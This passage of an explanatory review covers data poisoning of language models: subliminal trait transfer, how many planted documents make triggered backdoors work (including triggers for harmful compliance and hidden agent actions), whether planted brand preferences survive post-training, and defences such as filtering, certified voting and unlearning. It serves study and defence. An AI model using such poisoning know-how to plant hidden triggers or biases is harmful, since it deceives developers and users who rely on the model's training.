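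Cloud and colleagues' own tests fitted this account, since they found no transfer between independently initialised models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since found exceptions. They trained many students on number lists from teachers that favoured a certain animal, and compared them with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. They counted how many students gave the animal a higher probability than any control did. Chance alone would rarely put more than about 4% of students in that group. These are the results for Pythia, a family of small open models:

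| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same random parameters before pretraining, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different random parameters, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The theory applies to the first row, where the effect was by far the strongest. It doesn't account for the other rows, and Tang and colleagues also found weak transfer between models of different sizes and architectures. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after prolonged training that damaged the student's command of language.

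A teacher's preference changes how often it writes particular numbers, which may partly explain how students acquire the preference. When Tang and colleagues drew numbers at random with the same frequencies, Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference. OLMo students acquired 5% to 36%, so the order of the numbers or their link to the prompt must matter more in those models. Earlier studies of larger models had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect.

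Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues, working mainly with two models of 7 and 4 billion parameters, found that transfer depended on the size of the adapter that held the changes and disappeared when they trained all the parameters instead. Transfer also depended on the opening instructions. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9%, when the test used the same standard instructions as the training, but in only 12.9% when the test had none. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the parameters, but their model had only 160 million.

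Transfer between different models is more reliable when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. Tang and colleagues had students write ordinary text that didn't mention animals, and trained them towards the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token. The teacher's fondness for bears passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. This is easier to explain than transfer through number lists, because the probabilities the student learns from include those for "bear". When the researchers excluded animal names from the probabilities, transfer fell sharply.

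Most of these experiments concern favourite animals, with a few on trees and colours, and none tried to promote a product. Two further results bring the effect closer to dataset pollution. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can pick up both the teacher's trait and related ones. Also in 2026, two other teams, led by Draganov and Aden-Ali, transferred preferences between different model families through ordinary text that they had filtered. If the same holds for brands, a developer who deletes every mention of Citroën from a model-written dataset could still train a student that prefers the brand.

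## How much polluted data does it take?

As corpora grow, an attacker has to plant more documents if the planted behaviour depends on the poison rate, but not if it depends on the poison count. A larger crawl also offers more pages on which to plant text. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, a poison rate of 0.1% would mean about 3 million polluted documents, more than 12,000 times as many as a poison count of 250.

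Evidence that the number of polluted examples matters comes mostly from effects that need a trigger, while evidence that their share of the training data matters comes mostly from effects that don't.

### From a rate to a count

Zhang and colleagues looked for the lowest rate at which their gibberish attack still worked. They pretrained models of all five sizes with polluted text at 0.1%, 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001% of tokens, then post-trained them on clean data. The attack worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and it had a clear effect from 0.001% upwards. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so lowering the rate also lowered the number of polluted tokens, and the experiment couldn't show which of the two mattered.

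In October 2025, Alexandra Souly and twelve co-authors varied the number of polluted documents separately from the amount of clean text. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard runs used 20 training tokens per parameter, which is roughly the best use of a fixed computing budget, so larger models trained on more clean text. For the two smallest sizes, the team also tried half and twice that amount. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 polluted documents at random positions. These documents began like ordinary text and turned into random tokens after a trigger.

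The team then added the trigger to 300 test prompts and measured how much the perplexity of the output rose, counting a rise of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise ended above 200 for models of every size.

A polluted document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison rate with 250 documents |
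|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The proportion of polluted data fell 22-fold from the smallest model to the largest, but the attack worked about equally well. It also began to work at a similar stage of training in every model, after a similar number of polluted documents, although the largest models had processed far more clean text by then.

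The two experiments roughly agree on the number of planted tokens needed. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear effect with 100,000 tokens and a clear one with a million, while Davies and Gal's attack failed with 168,000 and succeeded with 420,000. They agree less well on the share of the training data that must be polluted, because the 13-billion-parameter model learned the behaviour at 0.00016%, close to the 0.0001% at which Zhang and colleagues saw no clear effect. The comparison is loose because Zhang and colleagues tested their models after post-training, which may have removed weaker effects, and their polluted documents had a different form.

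### Why more clean text doesn't dilute a trigger

Clean text can weaken a planted association only if it teaches the model something different about the same words. A made-up trigger appears nowhere in the clean text, so the model has no other examples of what follows it. In the formula for competing statements, (c + k)/(n + k), both n and c are zero, and the result is 100% for any number k of planted documents. The attacker therefore needs only enough planted documents for the model to learn the association.

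Davies and Gal tested this on Pythia, using a trigger that switched the output from English to German. They took three copies of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean training text. All three learned the behaviour within four batches of polluted documents, so a fourfold difference in earlier clean training had no visible effect.

However, those four batches held about 4,000 documents, far more than 250. In related runs, the model needed more polluted documents when each batch contained many of them. The team suspects that learning takes a certain number of separate parameter updates, and a batch produces only one update however many polluted documents it contains.

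The same team also fine-tuned (gave further training to) Llama 3.1, an assistant with 8 billion parameters, to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the harmless instructions in the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of polluted examples needed. These extra instructions had nothing to do with harmful requests, so the experiment shows that unrelated clean data offer little protection. The set also included harmful requests that the model learned to refuse, but the team always kept their number equal to the number of polluted examples. It therefore did not test what effect a large surplus of refusals would have.

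Closely related clean data can even strengthen a triggered effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They trained a copy of the original model on these lists, which contained no German, and it still answered Michael in English. They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the copy responded in German to 72% of questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Longer training on the polluted lists alone did not have this effect.

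Their explanation is that the polluted lists alone don't show whether German goes with number lists or with Michael. Clean lists for other users rule out the first possibility. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model, in which the share of the trait that passes to the student is

$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of polluted and clean examples, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the polluted ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, values chosen for illustration, and closely matching clean examples (q = 1), 5,000 polluted lists give L = 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 clean lists. As $n_c$ grows further, the last term disappears:

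$$L\to\frac{1}{1+c/n_p}$$

This limit depends only on the number of polluted lists, so for 500 of them it is 25% however much clean data there is. In the experiments, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model needed about 500 polluted lists to learn the behaviour when it also trained on 100,000 clean ones.

The formula would explain the pretraining result, since clean text is always plentiful there. But Clarke and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, and they describe the formula as a simplified hypothesis. They also found that more clean data weakened the effect again once batches averaged less than one polluted example. In Davies and Gal's corpora, the 250 polluted documents averaged far less than one per batch.

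Some triggered attacks do seem to depend on the percentage of data that is polluted. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Rando and Tramèr in which the attacker polluted the data recording which answers people preferred. A trigger meant to make the model comply with every kind of harmful request failed when less than about 5% of that data was polluted.

### Different behaviours need different counts

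"Near-constant" in the title of Davies and Gal's paper means that the number of polluted examples needed hardly changes with the size of the dataset, though it varies greatly with the behaviour being taught and the training method. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that 23 polluted examples, 4.2% of a small training set, were enough to make a trigger work more than 90% of the time in a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

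Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, needed many more polluted examples to make an AI agent take an extra, harmful action when a trigger is present. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, with 25 to 3,181 polluted examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. The model never learned the behaviour from fewer than 750 polluted examples, and even 750 were too few when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 polluted examples, but showed no steady trend when the runs were grouped by the polluted share of the data.

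This supports the idea that the number of polluted examples matters, but only over a narrow range, because the largest clean set was just four times the size of the smallest. The threshold was also not sharp. Four runs with the same numbers of polluted and clean examples, differing only in random seed, had success rates from 23% to 99.7%, although their training losses were almost identical.

The ratio of polluted to clean examples still affected whether the behaviour stayed hidden. When polluted examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 models that had learned the behaviour showed it on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. When polluted examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that limit. An attacker who adds more polluted examples to make success more likely may therefore produce a model that also shows the behaviour without the trigger.

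*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* gives a reason not to treat 250 as a general figure. The researchers planted a harmful command in the pretraining data of a 4-billion-parameter model, post-trained the model on clean data, and tested it on about 1,000 prompts containing the trigger. They counted a prompt as a success if the model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Poison rate | Polluted documents | Prompts with at least one success |
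|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | about 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% |

The success rates at the two lower doses correspond to about 8 and 14 prompts, and each comes from a single training run, so the apparent rise at the lowest dose is probably chance. Results varied between runs even at the highest dose, where the run in the table scored 20.0% but the average of three runs was 10.5%.

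This variation alone can't explain a fall from 20.0% to 0.8%. About 50,000 documents, 200 times as many as Davies and Gal needed, had almost no effect. This is probably partly because the behaviour had to survive post-training, while Davies and Gal tested for gibberish straight after pretraining. The trigger also made a large difference. With another kind of trigger and a rate of 0.1%, the success rate averaged 92.7%. All these models were trained on 100 billion tokens, so the results show how the effect weakens with less polluted data, but not whether the rate or the number of polluted documents is responsible.

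### Opinions and facts without a trigger

A planted opinion about a familiar subject has to compete with everything else in the corpus on that subject. Suppose 500 clean documents compare the seats of Citroën and Renault and favour each equally often. If someone adds 250 that favour Citroën, the share in its favour rises to

$$\frac{250+250}{500+250}\approx 66.7\%$$

With a million clean documents, again evenly divided, the same 250 raise it to only

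$$\frac{500{,}000+250}{1{,}000{,}000+250}\approx 50.01\%$$

Reaching two thirds would now take 500,000 planted documents. In general, it takes half as many planted documents as there are clean ones on the subject. These figures come from a simplified formula, and nobody has measured such a relationship in a large model.

If the reasoning is right, the right measure is the polluted share of the text on the subject, rather than the polluted share of the whole corpus or the number of polluted documents. For a subject such as car seats, clean text probably grows with the corpus, so an attacker would have to pollute a roughly constant share of the corpus. For an obscure company or a recent event, even a large corpus may contain little clean text, so a small, fixed number of polluted documents could be enough.

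Earlier results fit this account but don't test it directly. When half of Churina and colleagues' training texts were false, each false fact appeared in hundreds of texts, yet the models gave the false answer less than a third of the time. In Krestnikov's small models, preference for a consistent false rule rose with the rule's share of the solutions, and Graf and colleagues found a stronger brand preference at a higher poison rate. But none of these comparisons varied the count while holding the rate fixed. In Halder and colleagues' power law, general damage, which also needs no trigger, grows with the rate.

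*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct test. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 on answers from a model instructed to favour Catholicism, after removing every visible reference to Catholicism from the answers. They then measured how often Gemma named Catholicism as its favourite religion. With the polluted share of the dataset fixed at 40%, 2,000 polluted examples had as strong an effect as 4,000. Draganov and colleagues point out that this contradicts what Davies and Gal found for triggers.

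The clean examples in this experiment were ordinary answers that did not argue against Catholicism, so the car seat example doesn't directly explain the result. The polluted examples may have carried the preference in faint patterns of wording. If so, clean answers to similar requests would weaken those patterns by training the model on the usual wording, even though they never mention religion. The model would have no way to tell from the prompts which kind of answer to learn from.

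Results on subliminal learning are similar. According to Clarke and colleagues, a 2025 study by Schrodi and co-authors found that a student model barely picked up its teacher's preference when 25% of the training data came from an unbiased teacher. In the German experiment, Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the prompts, so that nothing distinguished polluted from clean requests. The effect disappeared in all nine settings, including some in which the model had answered Michael in German more than 90% of the time.

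The evidence for rate dependence is more limited than the evidence for a constant count. Draganov and colleagues tested it for only one target and with at most 10,000 examples, far from the conditions of pretraining. The kind of request used in training also mattered. With 5,000 polluted examples and no clean ones, Gemma named Catholicism in more than half of the tests after training on one kind of request, but in fewer than a fifth after training on another. No published experiment seems to have repeated Davies and Gal's design with an untriggered belief, keeping the number of planted documents fixed while increasing the amount of clean text on the subject.

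### Do larger models need a smaller dose?

Larger models generally learn more from each example, so they might learn planted behaviour from fewer examples. According to Davies and Gal, Bowen and colleagues concluded in 2024 that larger models are more susceptible to pollution. Abbas and colleagues describe what appears to be the same study, in which a model with 72 billion parameters learned hidden harmful behaviour much more easily than one with 1.5 billion.

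Several later experiments also found that larger models are easier to pollute. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, a reliable trigger took 23 examples in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 15 or fewer in a model with 7 billion. Draganov and colleagues trained Gemma models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters on the same datasets, each of which favoured one of 30 public figures, and the larger models picked up the preference for more of the figures. The increase with size was steepest in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. With the more effective trigger and 0.1% of the data polluted in each case, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% in a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% with 1.7 billion and 92.7% with 4 billion. The researchers suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training.

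Zhang and colleagues found a less consistent pattern. Larger models were more vulnerable to a trigger that made them repeat their private instructions, but the other attacks showed no clear relation to model size. The models' limited training may have hidden such a relation. The paper also cites Rando and Tramèr's study of preference data, which found no clear relation to size either.

In Davies and Gal's experiments, 250 polluted documents worked equally well on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Model size may still matter, because the larger models also trained on more clean text. If clean text dilutes the pollution slightly and larger models learn from fewer examples, the two effects could cancel out. The team favours this explanation and expects larger models trained on more data to become increasingly vulnerable.

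Their extra runs give it only limited support. For models with 600 million and 2 billion parameters, a fourfold difference in the amount of clean text hardly changed the result. If clean text has almost no effect, greater size has little to cancel out. Size may not matter much for an association as easy to learn as producing gibberish after a trigger. It may matter more for complex behaviour, such as an agent's actions, which a small model may fail to learn at all.

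None of these pretraining experiments went beyond 13 billion parameters or 260 billion tokens. In a 2-trillion-token corpus, the size of Llama 2's, 420,000 planted tokens would make up about 0.00002% of the data. That is an eighth of the lowest rate at which Davies and Gal showed that the attack works.

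## Does the effect survive later training, and what removes it?

Most people use a model only after its developer has post-trained it, so planted pretraining text matters to them only if its effect survives that step. To measure how much of a planted preference remains, Graf and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes with planted text making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of tokens. In each run, the planted text promoted one company from one of three pairs, such as Citroën over Renault. They then trained every model on clean chat and safety examples from the collection used to train Olmo 3.

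The table shows results for the 0.1% rate. Each shift is the difference, in percentage points, between the polluted models and a clean model of the same size at the same stage, averaged over the three pairs. The last column is for planted passages that didn't label the question and the answer.

| Parameters | Shift before post-training | Shift after post-training | Share that remained | Shift after post-training, unlabelled passages |
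|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% | 9.0 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% | 7.7 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% | 2.0 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% | 0.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% | −0.3 |

Post-training reduced the shift in the largest model from 19.0 points to 2.6. Smaller models kept more of it, even though post-training was a larger part of their total training. All sizes went through the same post-training, while pretraining text grew with model size, from about 2.6 billion tokens to 52 billion.

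How much of the effect survived also depended on the format of the planted passages. Some runs labelled the two parts "User" and "Assistant", some used "Q" and "A", and some had no labels. Before post-training, all three formats shifted the largest model by 18 to 19 points. After post-training, the labelled formats still shifted it by 2.6 and 2.2 points, but the unlabelled passages no longer had an effect. Unlabelled text looks most like an ordinary comment and is the hardest to filter out, so a stealthier attack may have less effect on a large assistant. In the two smallest models, however, unlabelled passages had the most lasting effect.

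Part of the drop may come from a change in test format. Graf and colleagues tested each pretrained model in the format of its planted passages, but tested the post-trained models in the chat format they had just learned. A model could still prefer Citroën when continuing plain text but no longer show that preference in a chat. If larger models' behavior differs more between plain text and chat, that would also explain the trend with size.

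The remaining 2.6 points are hard to distinguish from chance because they amount to one or two answers on 60 held-out questions, 20 for each pair. The poison rate also no longer made a visible difference. In the largest post-trained model, the shift was 2.3 points at 0.001%, 3.3 at 0.01% and 2.6 at 0.1%. All three shifts are positive, but they are measured against the same clean model, so an unusually low score for that model would have raised them all.

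### Why another experiment found lasting effects

Zhang and colleagues planted 50 product preferences and 50 false facts, and found that polluted models still consistently leaned towards the planted answers after post-training. This conflicts less with Graf and colleagues' result than it seems to. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure the shift in beliefs before post-training, and they call an effect persistent if polluted models differ measurably from clean ones afterwards. If post-training had cut a shift from 60 points to 12, they would have called the effect persistent, while Graf and colleagues would have reported that post-training removed four fifths of it.

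The experiments also differed in several ways that could affect how much remained.

| | Graf and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters | 604 million to 7 billion |
| Planted tokens per belief at a 0.1% rate | About 52 million in the largest model | About 1 million |
| Format of planted text | One format per run | Dialogues in the formats of five existing chatbots |
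| Post-training | Example answers | Example answers, then preferences between answers |
| Held-out questions | 20 for each of 3 pairs | 10 for each of 100 comparisons |

More planted text doesn't explain why the effect lasted in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, because they used far less per belief than Graf and colleagues used per preference. At Graf and colleagues' lowest rate, a single preference made up 0.001% of the corpus, about the same share as each belief in Zhang's experiment. Even at that rate, the shift in Graf's largest model fell from 11.2 points to 2.3 after later training.

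Model size is also an unlikely explanation. Zhang and colleagues tested two models, with 604 million and 1 billion parameters, in the size range where Graf and colleagues saw most of the effect disappear. The larger models Zhang and colleagues tested showed no clear trend.

The format and the post-training data are more plausible causes. A model trained on the same preference in five chat formats may carry it over to a sixth more easily than a model trained on it in only one. One set of post-training examples may also have moved its model further from the pretrained state than the other set did. Training copies of the same polluted model on each set would help separate these explanations.

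The number of test questions affects how small a shift each experiment could detect. A score near 50% has a standard error of about 6 points with 60 independent questions and about 2 points with 500. Comparing two models on the same questions reduces the error, but 60 questions are still too few to show whether a shift of 2 or 3 points is real.

### Triggers after post-training

Triggered behaviour can survive post-training almost intact. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the more effective trigger worked on 92.0% of test prompts after the 4-billion-parameter model had trained on example answers, 91.3% after training on preferences and 92.7% after training with rewards. The rate had been low straight after pretraining, when the model hadn't yet learned the format of the conversations, so clean post-training made the planted behaviour appear more often.

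This attack grew stronger with model size, while the brand preference faded. Clean post-training examples don't contain the trigger, so training on them probably does little to change how the model responds to it. Many of these examples are ordinary questions and answers, which resemble the situations where an untriggered preference would show.

Post-training can remove a triggered behaviour when the training examples directly oppose it. Only one of the four attacks that Zhang and colleagues tried had no measurable effect after post-training. That attack used a trigger to make models comply with harmful requests, and the post-training data included safe answers to such requests. The trigger still often made the models' answers incoherent, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models were too weak to learn the full behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues had earlier found that safety training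 failed to remove planted behaviour, but they had planted it by fine-tuning a finished model.

### Checking where text came from

Developers can try to keep planted text out before training. For comments, Graf and colleagues propose three measures, none of which they tested:

- **Comment-aware extraction:** The software that turns web pages into plain text could remove comments, or apply stricter filters to them than to the main text.
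- **Provenance checks:** Developers could flag pages where anyone can post without an account, or give them less weight in training.
- **Comparing snapshots:** Developers could compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat newly added user text as riskier.

If the software recognises a page's comment section, removing it would block the route that HalfLife measures and keep the main text. This would help less on forums, where users' posts are the main text. Provenance checks can miss text from people who have registered an account or bought an expired domain. Comparing snapshots requires at least two copies of a page, and would flag genuine new comments as well as planted ones.

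Website operators could also require accounts, limit how fast people can post, and look for repetitive comments. WordPress runs about 85% of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues found, so changes to its default settings could reach many sites at once.

### What filtering costs

The quality filters in the HalfLife test were poor at separating planted comments from ordinary ones, so a developer who relies on them removes almost as large a share of the ordinary pages as of the polluted ones.

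Even a much more accurate filter would remove far more good text than bad, because polluted documents are so rare. Suppose a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, with 3.15 billion documents, contains 250 polluted ones. A filter that caught 92% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of clean documents would remove 230 polluted documents and about 31.5 million clean ones. A developer might well accept that loss, since removing 1% of a corpus would do little harm if the removals were spread evenly. The filter could also leave too few polluted documents for a trigger to work, unless the attacker planted more to replace those removed.

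The loss is more serious when it falls on one subject or group. Zhang and colleagues point out that rule-based filters miss harmful text and can also erase the experiences of marginalised people. If a filter mistook half of the 200 ordinary documents about a rare disease for planted ones, it could make the model worse on that disease even without an attack.

Zhang and colleagues expect a perplexity filter to catch some gibberish and a toxicity filter to catch some harmful dialogues. Both could miss a fluent, inoffensive sentence that recommends HP over Epson. Even thorough filtering may not be enough, since Draganov and colleagues found that a hidden preference survived all 11 data-level defences they tested.

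### Checking claims against a knowledge base

Software can check claims directly when a subject has an agreed body of facts. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of risks in health care, calls expert screening of whole training sets impractical and too expensive. Alber and colleagues, who planted false medical claims in copies of the Pile, instead built a tool that checks a model's answers. It compares medical claims with a knowledge graph, a database of known relations such as which drug treats which disease, and flags those that don't match.

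According to Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the tool caught 91.9% of the harmful content, a figure known as its recall R. Its F1 score, which combines recall with precision P, the share of flags that are correct, was 85.7%. The definition of the score then gives the precision:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}\quad\Rightarrow\quad P=\frac{0.857\times 0.919}{2\times 0.919-0.857}\approx 0.80$$

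Roughly one flag in five was a false alarm. Artsi and colleagues give the precision as 81.3%, which doesn't quite fit the other two figures.

False alarms would make up more of the flags if harmful content were rarer than in the test. If half of the test items were harmful, the tool must have wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. At that rate, fewer than one in four flags would be correct for a model that gave harmful content in 7% of its answers. A hospital could use such a tool to decide which answers a doctor should check, but if it blocked every flagged answer, most of the blocked answers would be harmless.

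The tool leaves the model unchanged, so anyone who runs the model without it gets the false answers. The knowledge graph must also be complete and up to date, or the tool may flag a true claim about a new treatment. A similar check would help little with brand preferences, because no database could list the correct view on whether Citroën's seats are better than Renault's.

### Separate models and a vote

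A developer can limit the influence of any one polluted example by dividing the training data among many models, so that each example affects only one of them, and having the models vote on each answer. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends this method from classifiers to text generation. The method gives a certified guarantee, which is a mathematical proof that an attacker who changes up to a certain number of examples can't change the result.

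Suppose the leading answer gets $V_1$ votes and the runner-up gets $V_2$. In the worst case, each changed example switches one model from the leader to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. An attacker who changes k examples therefore can't overturn the result if

$$V_1-V_2\ge 2k+1$$

If 400 of 500 models choose one answer and 60 choose another, the gap is 340, and the result is safe against any 169 changes to the training data. The proof holds whatever the attacker writes, and it also covers examples that were already polluted when the developer collected them.

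Guarantees against poisoning are harder to make for text because a model writes one token at a time, and changing an early token can change everything after it. Ghitu and Wicker distinguish two guarantees. Stability means that no token changes, while validity means that the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. Validity is often easier to guarantee, since many changes in wording are harmless. In one test, they divided a set of human preferences among 20 models. With one changed example, they could guarantee stability for an average of only about six tokens with the standard vote, but they could guarantee that the text wouldn't follow a specified unsafe answer for 20 to 25 tokens.

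In their largest test, they trained 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model to choose the right software tool for a request, giving each copy 100 of the 50,000 examples. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to change the copies' vote. That is close to the most the method can guarantee with 500 copies, which is 250. The guarantee doesn't ensure that the vote is correct. The copies' vote chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without this training.

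Running all 500 models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running them in parallel would cut that time but require much more hardware. Training only the last three layers of each model made answers about six times as fast, but lowered the median guarantee to 163 examples and accuracy to 54%.

The vote also worked against more pollution than the guarantee covers. Ghitu and Wicker polluted 10% of the preference data to promote a chosen name or topic, such as Tesla or immigration, in a model's answers. A single model trained on all the data promoted the target in up to 48.9% of cases, while a vote of 20 models did so in at most 6%. Each of the 20 models had probably trained on some of the pollution, since it was spread over the whole dataset. The vote may still have helped because each model promoted the target less than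 half the time, so a majority rarely did so at once. Voting would not remove a bias that most of the models shared.

The method's guarantee covers only data used after pretraining. All 500 models started from the same pretrained model, so any bias it already had would affect all of them. Protecting pretraining in the same way would mean dividing the corpus and pretraining hundreds of separate models, each on a small fraction of the text.

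### Corrective training

A developer can train a polluted model further on data they trust. Fendley and colleagues report that this worked quite well in some tests, but it took more clean data and training and didn't protect against every attack. Putting correct examples in the prompt also countered some attacks without changing the model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues suggest that continued clean training may eventually remove triggers in some settings, but they didn't test realistic post-training.

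General damage seems to be the easiest kind to repair. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) polluted a set of 50,000 small photographs to make an image classifier less accurate overall. They then trained the classifier further on only the unpolluted pictures, for a tenth as long as the original training.

| Polluted pictures | Accuracy of the polluted model | After further clean training | Retrained from scratch without the polluted pictures |
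|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 81.7% | 87.7% | 89.2% |
| 1,000 | 77.2% | 87.6% | 89.2% |
| 1,250 | 69.6% | 86.7% | 89.2% |

In the worst case, further training recovered about 87% of the lost accuracy. Further training typically failed against attacks that made the classifier misclassify particular pictures, even though the classifier's overall accuracy stayed competitive.

The simplified account of late training suggests a reason for the difference. In that account, a model learns slowly in directions where the clean loss curves gently, so clean training would also be slow to undo a shift in those directions. General damage involves directions in which the clean loss rises steeply, so clean training corrects it quickly. A change that affects only a few unusual inputs can lie in directions where the clean loss is nearly flat, in which case clean training has little effect on it and an ordinary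 accuracy test barely detects it.

Pawelczyk and colleagues similarly suggest that polluted examples move a model's parameters at right angles to the directions in which clean examples would move them, so training on clean examples can't undo the change. An experiment with a simple linear model supported this. They also found that removing polluted examples required a larger change to a simple classifier than removing random clean ones. Neither test used a language model.

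For a planted opinion, the corrective text probably has to cover the same subject. In the earlier example, 28 of 40 documents (70%) favoured Citroën's seats after the attack. Adding 16 documents that favoured Renault's would reduce that share to half, but adding documents on other subjects would not change it. So the developer has to know which subject is affected and decide what the balance of opinion should be. Correcting a model's answer about a fact may also leave its decisions based on that fact unchanged. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) tests how closely such answers and decisions are linked.

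### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain training data, without retraining it from scratch. Researchers developed it largely for privacy, so that companies could remove a person's data from a trained model. Some methods reverse the training updates on the unwanted examples, which makes the model worse at predicting them. Others retrain only the last layers, add random noise while training on the remaining data, or weaken the parameters that matter most for the unwanted examples.

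Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight removal methods, including the further clean training described above. They gave each method a complete list of the polluted examples and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training. No method matched retraining across the different attacks. Running training backwards had some success against targeted attacks on the image classifier, but in the test of general damage it reduced accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing among ten categories. None of the methods removed the effect of a planted trigger word from a GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters that judged film reviews. Adding noise also lowered this model's accuracy by about 10 points.

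Unlearning can also appear to have worked when it hasn't. A common test checks whether a model still predicts the deleted examples unusually well, and by this test most of the methods looked successful. Pawelczyk and colleagues then tested the methods using examples with a known pattern of random noise added, too faint to affect the model's accuracy. They could still measure traces of the noise in the models after unlearning.

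These models are small and old by current standards, and a method could perform differently on a large assistant. For a model that size, however, a tenth of the original training computation would be a very large amount, and the developer would rarely have a complete list of the polluted examples.

Even retraining from scratch can fail if the list of polluted examples is incomplete, because the missed examples go back into the training data. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) notes that existing methods get rapidly worse when the developer has identified less than 80% of the polluted data. The consequences probably depend on the kind of attack. If an attacker plants 1,000 documents and the developer finds 700, the remaining 300 could still plant a trigger, since 250 were enough in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. If the attacker is instead trying to shift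 an opinion on which 500 clean documents are evenly divided, the same clean-up would lower the share of documents favouring the planted side from 83% to 69%, which would at least reduce the bias.

Some methods try to remove the effect when only some of the polluted examples are known. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) weakens the parameters that matter most for those known examples. This lowered a model's accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on.

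Developers could also try to complete the list by tracing a suspicious answer back to the training examples that caused it. Influence functions do this by estimating how the answer would differ if a given example were removed from the training data. But Li, Li and colleagues found in *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* that even the most advanced versions couldn't reliably link a polluted answer to the polluted data that caused it.

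A bias about one group of people is harder to remove because correct and incorrect training examples about the group look alike. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) describes a test on a classifier that had learned to treat every sentence mentioning LGBTQ people as harmless, including abusive ones. The aim was to make it recognise the abuse without flagging ordinary sentences about the same people. Further training and three unlearning methods kept the classifier accurate on ordinary sentences but only modestly reduced how often it accepted abusive ones.

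## How would a suspected effect be measured?

A developer must measure what the planted text changed to know whether a polluted model needs repair, or whether a repair has worked. A tester who already suspects a subject, such as Citroën and Renault, can compare the probabilities of two prepared answers, rate answers that the model writes itself, score its accuracy on the affected subject or group, or look at decisions based on its answers.

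All of these need a matched clean control. Tian and Rizoiu, in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, show how close the match can be. In the runs they describe most fully, they further trained two small models on short statements about countries and their capitals. For each of 11 countries, the polluted model saw 1,000 statements naming a wrong capital ("The capital of France is Berlin"), while the clean model saw 1,000 naming the right one. Both models also saw 465 true statements about each of these countries. The order of the texts, the training schedule and the random seed (the number that fixes chance choices during training, such as shuffling) were the same. A second clean model used the same texts as the first but a different seed, to show how much two clean models differ by chance.

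False statements made up about 35% of the training tokens and 68% of the statements about each target country, far more than an outsider could plant on the web.

### Comparing two prepared answers

As in the earlier brand tests, the tester takes two prepared answers to each question, identical except that the company names are swapped. The score is the share of questions for which the model gives the answer favouring Citroën a higher probability than the other, minus the same share for the clean control.

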